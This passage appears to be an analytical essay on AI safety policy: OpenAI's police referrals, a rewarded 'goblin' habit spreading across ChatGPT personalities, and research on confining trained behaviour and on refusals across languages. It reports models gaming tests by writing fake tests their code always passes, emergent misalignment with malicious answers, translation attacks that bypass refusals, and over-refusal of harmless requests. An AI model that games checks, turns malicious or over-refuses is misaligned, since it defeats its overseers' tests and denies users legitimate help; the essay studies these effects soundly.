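The trade-off is the same as with the crisis banner, except that each false alarm now gives a harmless person's name to the police. OpenAI publishes no error rates, so these numbers are invented. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 accounts, and 100 of the users would attack someone if nobody stepped in. Under a strict test, the reviewers refer 30 of those 100 and about 50 of the 99,900 harmless users. Under a looser test, they refer 60 of the 100 and about 500 harmless users.

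| Test | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Looser | 60 | 500 | 11% |

The looser test finds 30 more dangerous people but also produces 450 more false referrals, or 15 for each extra correct one. Let *V* be the value of a correct referral and *C* the harm from a false one. Loosening the test does more good than harm if 30*V* is greater than 450*C*, that is, if *V* is more than 15 times *C*.

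*C* is small where a false referral leads only to a short, polite conversation with two officers at the door. Most people would accept 15 such visits for a real chance of preventing a killing. But if the police beat suspects or hold them for months without charge, *C* is very large. *V* may well be lower there too, because such a force could mishandle or ignore a correct report. Loosening the test can therefore be right in one country and wrong in another, even if reviewers are equally accurate in both.

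Reviewers may not be equally accurate everywhere, and serious violence is more common in some places than others. If only 50 of the 100,000 users were dangerous and the reviewers' error rates stayed the same, each extra correct referral would come with 30 false ones instead of 15. Reviewers who misread slang or dark humour in a language they know less well would raise that ratio further.

Real numbers would be hard to find to replace these invented ones, because when the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or there may never have been a plan. Counts of charges, convictions and weapons found would help, and OpenAI could publish them by country where the police share them.

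A looser test also gives staff more work. In the example, they have to prepare 560 referrals instead of 80. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they have to read. If the extra work forces them to hurry, they will make more mistakes of both kinds.

### Whether companies should have to warn the police

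Giansante argues that Canada should legally require AI companies to report. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals must report a patient they have reason to think poses a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable duty, so they choose their own threshold for reporting and face no penalty for choosing badly. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, similarly said it was unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report.

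This argument is persuasive about who should set the threshold. Eight people died in a Canadian town after a company in California applied a test that Canadians had not agreed to. The argument is less persuasive about what the threshold should be, because the comparison with doctors is loose. A doctor usually knows the patient and can ask another question, whereas an OpenAI reviewer has a stranger's transcript, which may be translated or fictional.

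One partial answer might be to follow the model for Canadian banks, which send their reports to a financial intelligence agency that decides what to pass on to the police. Giansante reports that Solomon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a similar arrangement, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI would still find the cases, but people who know the country would judge them. The drawback is that more strangers would read private conversations, many of which are harmless.

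The privacy objection concerns those harmless conversations. People tell a chatbot about anger and frightening thoughts partly because they don't expect anyone to act on them. If they fear a police visit, some will stop talking, including people whom ChatGPT might have calmed down or directed to help. Others will move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company monitors their conversations. Nobody seems to have measured these effects. O'Leary acknowledged the tension when she wrote that OpenAI had to look for signs of serious violence while protecting the vast majority of users, who use its tools responsibly.

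Privacy alone is a weak reason to stay silent about a credible plan to kill someone. It carries more weight under a looser test for reporting, when most of the people reported may be harmless. It becomes a human rights argument when the report goes to a police force that tortures people or serves the ruling party. OpenAI's April post lists threats against public officials among the dangers, and in some countries a furious remark about the president counts as such a threat.

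A legal duty could make that problem worse outside Canada. Other governments could copy the duty but define a threat in their own way, and OpenAI would find it harder to refuse them after accepting the principle in Canada.

### Which police get the report

Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post contains a safeguard for users in countries with abusive police. OpenAI's worldwide red-line principles, discussed later with its national versions of ChatGPT, concern how people may use its models. The closest published rule is in its policy on government requests for user data, in force since January. Under that policy, OpenAI (2026) will disclose data in response to legal process only if the process is consistent with international human rights laws, principles and norms.

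The human rights condition is useful but does not cover referrals, because it applies when a government requests data through legal process, and OpenAI starts referrals itself. A referral about imminent violence looks much more like an emergency disclosure, which the policy treats separately and which depends on a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's staff seem to have been cautious with emergency requests from governments, since they disclosed data for only one of the ten they received in late 2025. But they may not be as cautious when the company's own reviewers are alarmed.

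The Brazilian case suggests that an informal safeguard may exist. OpenAI told the FBI, and American officials then chose to tell Brazil. Presumably they could have withheld the same report from a government that might misuse it. But that would leave the decision to another country's police, under rules that ordinary Brazilians can't see. One case also doesn't show that OpenAI always works this way.

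OpenAI could publish its own rule, under which it would look for the same warning signs in every country but vary its response. Where it has reason to trust the police, it could use the looser test. Elsewhere it could require much stronger evidence before telling the authorities, and otherwise rely on steps that do less damage when they are mistaken, such as ending the chat, closing the account or, for a teenager with a linked account, alerting a parent. OpenAI would have to decide which governments to distrust and defend that list to them. Closing an account also does little to protect the person the user was threatening, so people would sometimes come to harm because OpenAI had not reported the threat.

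## How behaviour rewarded in one ChatGPT personality spread to the others

OpenAI can give its staff a different rule on police reports for each country, but it has much less control over where a behaviour appears once it has trained a model to show it. In 2025 and 2026, a habit of mentioning goblins, which the company had accidentally rewarded in one optional ChatGPT personality, turned up in the rest of the product and then in a later model that never offered the personality. The habit did little harm, but OpenAI measured it in some detail, which makes it a useful case of spillover, an effect of a change outside its intended scope.

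### A reward for creature words

ChatGPT lets users choose the style and tone of its replies. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt describing an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models with a reward that favoured answers in the Nerdy style.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly noticed the model's frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked them to include the word in their check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

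After the release of GPT-5.4, ChatGPT mentioned the creatures much more often, and this time staff found a pattern. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Still, a third of those mentions were in conversations with users who had not chosen Nerdy.

These figures don't show that training was at fault, because a prompt asking for playful language might be enough to make the model mention goblins. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The percentage doesn't measure how much higher those scores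 were.

OpenAI then tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present.

Goblin mentions can rise by a similar proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, yet by very different amounts. Suppose the model starts by mentioning goblins in 1% of answers with the prompt and 0.01% without it (these numbers are invented). If both rates rise fivefold, they reach 5% and 0.05%. The habit has grown just as fast outside Nerdy, but anyone looking only at the totals would think it had stayed inside.

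OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the training for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. That is the most likely explanation, though training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and comparing the two would be a cleaner test.

### How the habit reached the next model

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, and some of those answers happen to mention goblins. The model learns to produce more answers like them, so goblins appear more often in the text it writes during training. OpenAI then uses some of that text as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to mention goblins, and its new answers can become examples too.

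When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" that the model could imitate. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search doesn't show how much of the spread came from reused examples and how much came directly from training one set of weights under the Nerdy prompt.

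OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But they rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

Retiring the Nerdy personality removed the prompt that produced most of the goblin references but did not change the model's weights. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered examples containing them out of its training data, so that later training would not reinforce the habit. These changes could not undo what GPT-5.5 had already learned.

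For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reported. The public learned of this when OpenAI posted Codex's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* noted that the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

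OpenAI published a short command for running Codex without the instruction. Any Codex user can therefore turn the instruction off for themselves in seconds, though they can't undo the training that made it necessary.

### What this means for a fix meant for one country

Suppose OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be more cautious about suicide in Poland, and rewards cautious replies only when the system prompt says that the user is Polish. The goblin case shows that such a reward can still change how the model behaves with other users, and that withdrawing the Polish version might not be enough to undo the change. The behaviour could remain in the weights, and could pass to the next model if the old model's answers are reused in training.

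We can't estimate from this case how likely a national fix is to spread to other countries. OpenAI rewarded goblin metaphors by accident and did not look for them in other personalities until people complained, whereas a company that trained a national fix on purpose could check other countries from the start. Goblin metaphors are also a stylistic habit that can appear in answers on almost any subject, while a rule about suicide would come up less often.

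The condition in the goblin case was a personality, not a jurisdiction. A model has only indirect signs of which country's law applies to a conversation, such as a line in the system prompt or the user's language. The goblin case is most relevant when a company marks the country with a prompt. Whether training carries over between languages is a separate question with its own evidence.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the case experimentally by training two small open models to use the word "goblin" under one system prompt and measuring how often they used it under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. With some more unusual training prompts, the word spread much less to other prompts.

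The experimenters think this happens because a model has a default character, which it shows without special instructions and which influences its behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt produces a character close to the default, training changes the default too, and the effect spreads to other prompts. To test this, they trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 prompts. Before each training run, they measured how far the prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further it moved, the less the behaviour spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

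This is worrying for corrections meant for one country. A prompt that only adds "the user is in Poland" probably leaves the model close to its default, so a behaviour trained under it might spread widely. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment was about personas, not countries. Zhao and colleagues also warn that distance predicts which training prompts will cause more spread than others, but not how far a particular behaviour will spread.

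How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the model's earlier training. When researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then trained it to do so again under other prompts, the gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. The goblin training also narrowed the gap for agreeing with users' wrong answers, from 20.7 points to 7.4. A correction that stayed in one country in one version of a model could therefore spread to others in the next version, even if the company trained the correction in the same way.

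### When narrow training changes unrelated answers

Mentions of goblins spread from one prompt to others, but the behaviour itself stayed the same. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow fault changed its answers on unrelated subjects, a stranger kind of spillover that they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

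Betley's team used two comparison datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other contained the same flawed code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly malicious in the original tests. Since the flawed code was identical in two of the three datasets, the difference seems to lie in what it implied about an assistant that would give users flawed code they hadn't requested.

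Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did so by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, the training method that led to the goblins. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0.0% to 40.7%.

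The size of the effect varies widely. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of the six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread was fairly predictable. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models gave less malicious answers to questions that lay further from the training data in their internal representations, with an average correlation of -0.73. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

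There is also some doubt about how easily developers can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that a model trained on risky financial advice recovered after about 40 examples. But their good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they made the lengths similar.

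These experiments show that testing only the topic a fix was meant to change is not enough. A company that trains a model on Polish rules about suicide should also test its replies on other topics, such as medicine or family disputes. The experiments taught models to do something bad, so they don't show that a well-meant national rule would turn a chatbot malicious.

Even then, ordinary tests may miss the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python text, which resembled the insecure examples. Someone who tested the model only without that prompt would have passed it. By the same reasoning, a British regulator who tests a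 model under British instructions may learn little about how it behaves under Polish ones.

### Ways to keep a trained behaviour in its place

Zhao and colleagues propose a fairly direct remedy. While training the new behaviour under one prompt, they also penalise the model for changing its answers when it has no system prompt. In simplified form, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

*error on the new behaviour + difference between the old and new models' default answers*

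The second term acts as an anchor. In the goblin experiment it greatly reduced the spread without weakening the habit where the researchers wanted it:

| Model and method | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the anchor | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 60.1% | 50.5% |
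| Llama-3.1-8B, with the anchor | 64.0% | 6.1% |

This is close to what a national fix needs, although nobody has shown that it works as well in a model of ChatGPT's size. In reinforcement learning, the anchor may also keep a model from learning a behaviour where it is wanted. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B could earn full marks on programming problems by writing a fake test that its own code would always pass. After ordinary training it cheated in 42–55% of answers, depending on the prompt. With the anchor it cheated in at most 0.2%, even under the prompt used for training. This was a good result because cheating was unwanted everywhere. But if the rewarded behaviour were following a Polish safety rule, the anchor might stop the model from learning it even in Poland.

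In a different method, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then remove it when the model goes into use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers argue that training changes the model's general behaviour less because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish.

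The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets when the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt, and they spread to other personalities anyway. This may not be a counterexample to inoculation, because the prompt asked for playfulness and, at least in the part OpenAI published, did not mention creatures. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction protected against emergent misalignment only if it described the behaviour in question. However, they studied only supervised fine-tuning. In Zhao's programming experiment, which used reinforcement learning, inoculation still left cheating rates of 23–45%.

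For a national fix, the method would mean training the model under a prompt that states the local rule, in the hope that it follows the rule only when given that prompt. But other prompts can also trigger behaviour trained this way. Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on data that would otherwise lead it to identify as Hitler. With no system prompt, the trained model almost never did so, but some copies did when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If national rules behaved the same way, telling the model not to apply the Polish rule in Britain might make the model apply it there.

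Africa and Holmes tried to solve this by replacing the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type. In one test with reckless sports advice, typing the original instruction brought back misaligned answers from a Qwen model 32% of the time after an improved form of inoculation, but 0.1% of the time after training with the invented word. However, the technique failed on flattery and harassment, and in one of the three models it removed part of a harmless trait that the researchers wanted to keep.

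Developers can also put the behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the main model unchanged. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes using an adapter to hold an unwanted trait during training, then removing it before release. The basic version created far fewer surprising triggers than inoculation prompting, but in the sports test by Africa and Holmes, this method also erased the harmless trait.

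A company making a correction for one country could use an adapter more simply, by training one on the Polish rule and loading it only for Polish users. Users elsewhere would get the model without the adapter, so the rule could not spread to them through the weights. The adapter could still change the model's answers to Polish users on unrelated topics. Rao and colleagues trained only adapters, with the main model frozen, and still produced emergent misalignment.

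Instructions outside the weights, such as system prompts, also keep one country's corrections separate from another's and cost much less, but they are less reliable at overriding what a model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request in their test, then added a system prompt telling it to refuse. It still accepted 26.2% of the requests, whereas the original model had accepted none.

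For most national fixes, it makes sense to start with an instruction and use a separate adapter if the instruction proves too weak. Anchored training makes more sense when a company can serve only one set of weights, and inoculation is a poor way to confine a fix that people in one country want. Whichever method it chose, OpenAI would have to label answers written under the Polish rule and keep them out of the training data for its next shared model. Otherwise the rule could spread to Britain through that data, as OpenAI thinks the goblins spread between personalities.

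## Whether safety training carries over to other languages and cultures

The goblin habit spread to parts of ChatGPT where nobody wanted it, but training a model to refuse harmful requests often doesn't spread far enough. Companies do most of this training in English and hope it will work everywhere, but it may not protect people who write in Latvian or Hausa. The training can also make the model refuse requests that are acceptable where the user lives.

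Researchers measure these failures separately. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

The refusal and attack success rates don't always add up to 100%, because a model can also reply with nonsense. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this in several models built for particular countries. CroissantLLM, a French model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0% of attacks, but it scored near chance on a test of general knowledge. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that a model refuses well or that it barely understood the question.

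### Training in one language and testing in twelve

In 2023 researchers translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little training text. GPT-4 complied 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026).

GPT-4 is long out of date, but *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports a similar gap in a small open model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English test questions and about 35% of the Latvian ones.

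To test how far training in one language reaches, the researchers took two sizes of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the models on harmful questions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. DPO makes the preferred answer, here the refusal, more likely relative to the other one. They had 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test questions in each of 12 European languages. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column is the average for Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

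| Model and training | English | Six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, refusals removed | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Llama 70B, trained in English only | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 70B, trained in all 12 languages | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 8B, refusals removed | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Llama 8B, trained in English only | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 8B, trained in all 12 languages | 1.2% | 6.0% |

In the larger model, English training produced most of the improvement in every language but left a clear gap, which was worst in Slovenian at 19.8%. Training in all 12 languages nearly closed the gap, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so the extra languages may not account for all of the further improvement. However, training in six high-resource languages, with six times as many examples as in English alone, still left an average of 5.2% in the other six languages, so the choice of languages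 seems to matter.

The smaller model did better with English training alone, which counts against the researchers' conclusion that English training is not enough. But this training also cut the share of replies in the user's own language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovenian user of this model would get fewer harmful answers but would often get a reply in the wrong language.

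Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained copies of the small model in one language each. They concluded that refusals transfer better between related languages. The copy trained in Spanish gave harmful answers to 1.9% of Portuguese questions and 23.8% of Latvian ones. The pattern has exceptions, though. The copy trained in Latvian gave harmful answers to 18.0% of questions in Lithuanian, Latvian's closest living relative, but only 11.3% of those in German.

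Safety training also carried over better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. English training brought the Latvian rate down to 6.2%, while Latvian training left the English rate at 35.0%. If this holds for other models, a correction that a small country makes in its own language will help others less than one made in English. The country could still share its finding, and the company could use it to write new training examples in English.

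All the training questions were harmful, and the preferred answer was always a refusal. The researchers checked that the models kept their general knowledge, but this check can't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Why Arabic and Twi give different answers

English safety training seems to carry over much better in an experiment with Arabic. For *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. They subtracted the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones to get a "safety vector", a direction associated with refusing. They then changed the model's weights slightly to push its activity in that direction.

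A vector derived from English prompts raised the refusal rate of Yi-6B, a Chinese model, from 34.6% to 77.8% on harmful requests in Arabic. A vector derived from Arabic prompts raised it only to 50.9%. The English vector may have worked better because the model had learned a clearer distinction between harmful and harmless requests in English. In Llama 3.2 1B, the two vectors worked about equally well in Arabic. Qwen2.5-7B already refused 98% of the Arabic requests before any change.

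The Arabic prompts were machine translated from English, so they don't show whether the fix covers harms specific to Arab countries. The Arabic results also include only harmful requests, but pushing a model towards refusal might make it refuse more harmless Arabic questions too. In English, the share of ordinary harmless instructions that Yi-6B answered fell only slightly, from 99.6% to 97.7%.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated harmful questions by machine, and native speakers corrected them. Native speakers then wrote a second version of each question that fitted local culture and ways of speaking. The researchers did not count refusals. They measured how much of the English safety signal appeared inside models of 7 to 8 billion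 parameters when they read the African prompts:

*retained share = (English direction · local direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)*

Each direction is the difference between a model's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts in that language. The dot is the dot product, which here measures how far one direction runs along the other. If the English direction is an arrow 10 units long, and the Twi direction runs 1 unit along it and 6 units sideways, the retained share is 10%. In that case, the model still separates harmful from harmless Twi prompts, but mostly in a way unrelated to how it separates them in English.

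The retained share was below 10% in every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. For Swahili in Mistral it was -7.4%, meaning that harmful prompts moved the model slightly away from the English refusal direction. The translated and localised prompts pointed in almost the same direction as each other, so most of the loss came with the change of language, not with adapting the questions to local culture.

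A retained share of 10% doesn't mean that 90% of attacks would succeed, because a model might refuse in Twi through some other internal mechanism, or be too weak in Twi to give a useful harmful answer.

The Arabic and African results don't necessarily conflict. Models have far more Arabic text to learn from than Twi, and the experiments tested different things. Abu Shairah and colleagues pushed the model towards refusal directly, while Oppong and colleagues measured whether a harmful prompt alone would move it that way. The same refusal mechanism could work in both languages even if a harmful question in Twi doesn't trigger it. None of these studies applied the English vector to Twi, which would be the obvious test.

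### One sentence, harmful and harmless

More refusal training may help if a correction fails to carry over to another language or culture and leaves people there unprotected. But it could make things worse if the correction has carried over and the model is refusing harmless requests. Telling these failures apart requires harmless test questions that closely resemble the harmful ones.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced such questions in 60 languages. They took 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, an existing test, and used a language model to replace the harmful words with blanks. The model could then translate the rest without refusing, and fill the blanks with general harmful terms, local harmful terms or harmless ones.

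In an invented example, the English request is "Write a post urging my neighbours to drive the ___ out of our village." A general harmful version fills the blank with "immigrants". For Poland, the local harmful version might use "Roma families" and the harmless one "wild boar". The two Polish requests are nearly identical, but the first could help start an attack on a minority, while the second is about protecting gardens.

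| Reply about Roma families | Reply about wild boar | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Helps | The correction works |
| Helps | Helps | It has not arrived |
| Refuses | Refuses | It has arrived but blocks too much |
| Helps | Refuses | The model reacts to the wrong words |

A test with only the first request would give the same score to a model that understands the difference and one that refuses both. The researchers' results for four open models show why this matters:

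| Model | Attack success, original English | Attack success, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo's protection often failed to carry over to other languages. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was very hard to attack in any language but refused nearly a third of harmless requests. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can resist attacks without refusing so many harmless requests.

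Llama was weakest in English, so English users don't always seem to be the best protected. In the tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the original Llama 3.1 70B also did worse in English (3.3%) than in German (0.4%), though it was worse still in Slovenian (7.4%). An English score is therefore a poor guide to other languages, where a model may do better or worse. Some of the difference in the template results may come from the wording, because the translated requests had new terms in the blanks.

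The over-refusal figures are uncertain, and GPT-OSS may be less overcautious than they suggest. Speakers of 11 languages reviewed a sample and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. If that held for the whole test, a model could refuse about a third of the requests labelled harmless and still match the reviewers' judgments.

Neuwinger and colleagues then used the same method to create training data. For the instruction-tuned version of Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, attack success fell from 10.3% to 1.4% and over-refusal fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. For Olmo-3-7B, attack success fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

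As with police referrals, whether the Olmo result is an improvement depends on how common the real danger is. If 50 out of 1,000 such requests were harmful, the training would prevent about nine harmful answers and cause about 162 extra refusals of harmless requests. That trade-off may be acceptable for bomb-making but not for rude jokes. Whether it is acceptable could also differ between countries, for example where people have few other places to ask about contraception.

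Adding local terms lowered the average attack success rate on the HarmBench requests for five of seven leading models. But when the researchers changed only whether the terms were general or local, fewer than half of the harmful requests that worked with either kind of term worked with both. This fits with the small average effect of localisation that Oppong and colleagues found inside their models, because an average can stay almost the same while the people who lose protection change.

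Some local harms have no English equivalent to translate. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. More refusal training wouldn't necessarily fix that, because the model needs information about what the products are.

### SafeWorld and later tests of local rules

Some requests are acceptable in one country but not in another. A 19-year-old who asks for cocktail recipes is below the drinking age in the United States but not in Germany, so a model that had learned the American rule would refuse a 19-year-old in Germany who can legally drink.

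*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test models on such differences. The researchers asked GPT-4-turbo to write 100 customs and laws for each of the 50 most populous countries, then to add variations for regions and ethnic groups. AI checks and human annotators filtered the results, leaving 7,447 customs and 6,652 public policies. The researchers made 2,342 test questions from these.

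The questions call for four kinds of response. If a user describes giving someone in China a green hat, which can cause offence there, the model should point out the problem. If the user names no country, it should cover the main places where the act could cause trouble. If the plan breaks no local rule, the model should just help. It should decline to compare legal systems or impose one group's rules on another.

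GPT-4-turbo gave the right kind of response only 28.5% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options. It scored only 33.2% even when the researchers gave it the relevant rule, so supplying a local rule is evidently not enough to make a model respond well. A much smaller model reached 47.3% after training on similar questions. But GPT-4-turbo had written the rules and questions and classified the responses, so the scores partly measure agreement with one American model.

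Researchers have since relied more on people and documents from the countries concerned. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures, because earlier multilingual tests mainly used translated English material. Choi and colleagues built a larger test covering ten countries, with one language for each. For each country, they wrote 450 attacks based on local crimes and disputes, such as fraud involving South Korea's large housing deposits. They also wrote 100 everyday requests per country that touch on a local custom or law in passing. For example, a request might mention throwing away bread, which people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

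Ten leading models noticed the problem in 83.2% of cases when the question was directly about it, but only 49.9% when it was a passing detail. They did best on the American requests, at 69.5%, and worst on the Indian ones, at 37.7%. Since the Indian requests were all in Hindi, the test can't show how much of the low score comes from weak Hindi and how much from weak knowledge of India.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted the attacks best, with only 2.8% succeeding, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at recognising local sensitivities, at 76.1%. The two abilities were not clearly related among the seven models whose weights are not public. A company therefore can't assume that a model that refuses dangerous requests in Turkish will also recognise what offends people in Türkiye.

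*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from governments instead. The researchers used 17 regulatory sources from 13 jurisdictions, including five from China and two from Saudi Arabia, to create 51,000 examples. Each example is labelled "safe" or "unsafe" depending on whether it breaks a rule extracted from those sources. Five AI models assigned the labels, and the researchers kept an example only when at least four agreed. Human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the labels in a sample.

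The researchers also built a filter that takes the relevant rule and the user's request as input. It caught 97% of the unsafe requests that they had disguised as routine professional questions, but wrongly flagged 19% of similar harmless ones. The filter is a convenient local layer because a company could change the rule for one country without retraining the shared model. This would also make it easy for a government to add a rule against criticism of itself.

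### Who decides what a country finds acceptable

SafeWorld's checks did not catch every mistake, even about the law. Yin and colleagues say India bans cow slaughter nationally, with exceptions in states such as West Bengal. India has no such national law. Its constitution encourages the states to ban the practice, and their rules differ. A model that followed this description would give people in some states wrong information about a very sensitive subject.

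Choi and colleagues had two native speakers review the items for each country. All the reviewers held a university degree and had lived in the country for at least 15 years. They are far better placed to catch mistakes than an American model, but two graduates can hardly represent all of India. The researchers acknowledge that their reviewers may not represent every cultural perspective. High agreement between two people from similar backgrounds doesn't solve this, because they may share blind spots.

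Using official documents avoids the problem of choosing reviewers, and an elected parliament has a better claim to speak for a country than two annotators do. A company also has to obey the law where it operates. But the documents behind BabelSafe include an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and a Canadian bill that never became law. Zhao and colleagues say that their sources are not all binding and that the test measures consistency with a stated policy, not legal compliance. Even so, it is odd to call a request "unsafe" because it conflicts with a failed bill.

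The harm is greatest for people who disagree with an existing law. Yin and colleagues chose topics on which local people broadly agree or for which official records exist, but an official record doesn't always reflect agreement. A law against homosexuality is an official record, but gay people living under it have not agreed to it. China's rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", which many Chinese dissidents reject. If a company trains a model to do well on a test that treats such rules as correct, the model may refuse to help the people who most need to discuss them.

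Warning a user about a local law has a different effect from refusing to help. Suppose someone in a country with a blasphemy law asks a model for help with an article criticising religion. A warning that publication could lead to prison is useful even to a committed dissenter, but a refusal enforces the law on the government's behalf, perhaps more thoroughly than its police could. Choi and colleagues include blasphemy and insults to the monarch among their legal topics. They give credit for recognising the sensitivity, so a model can warn the user and still help, which a label of "safe" or "unsafe" would not allow for.

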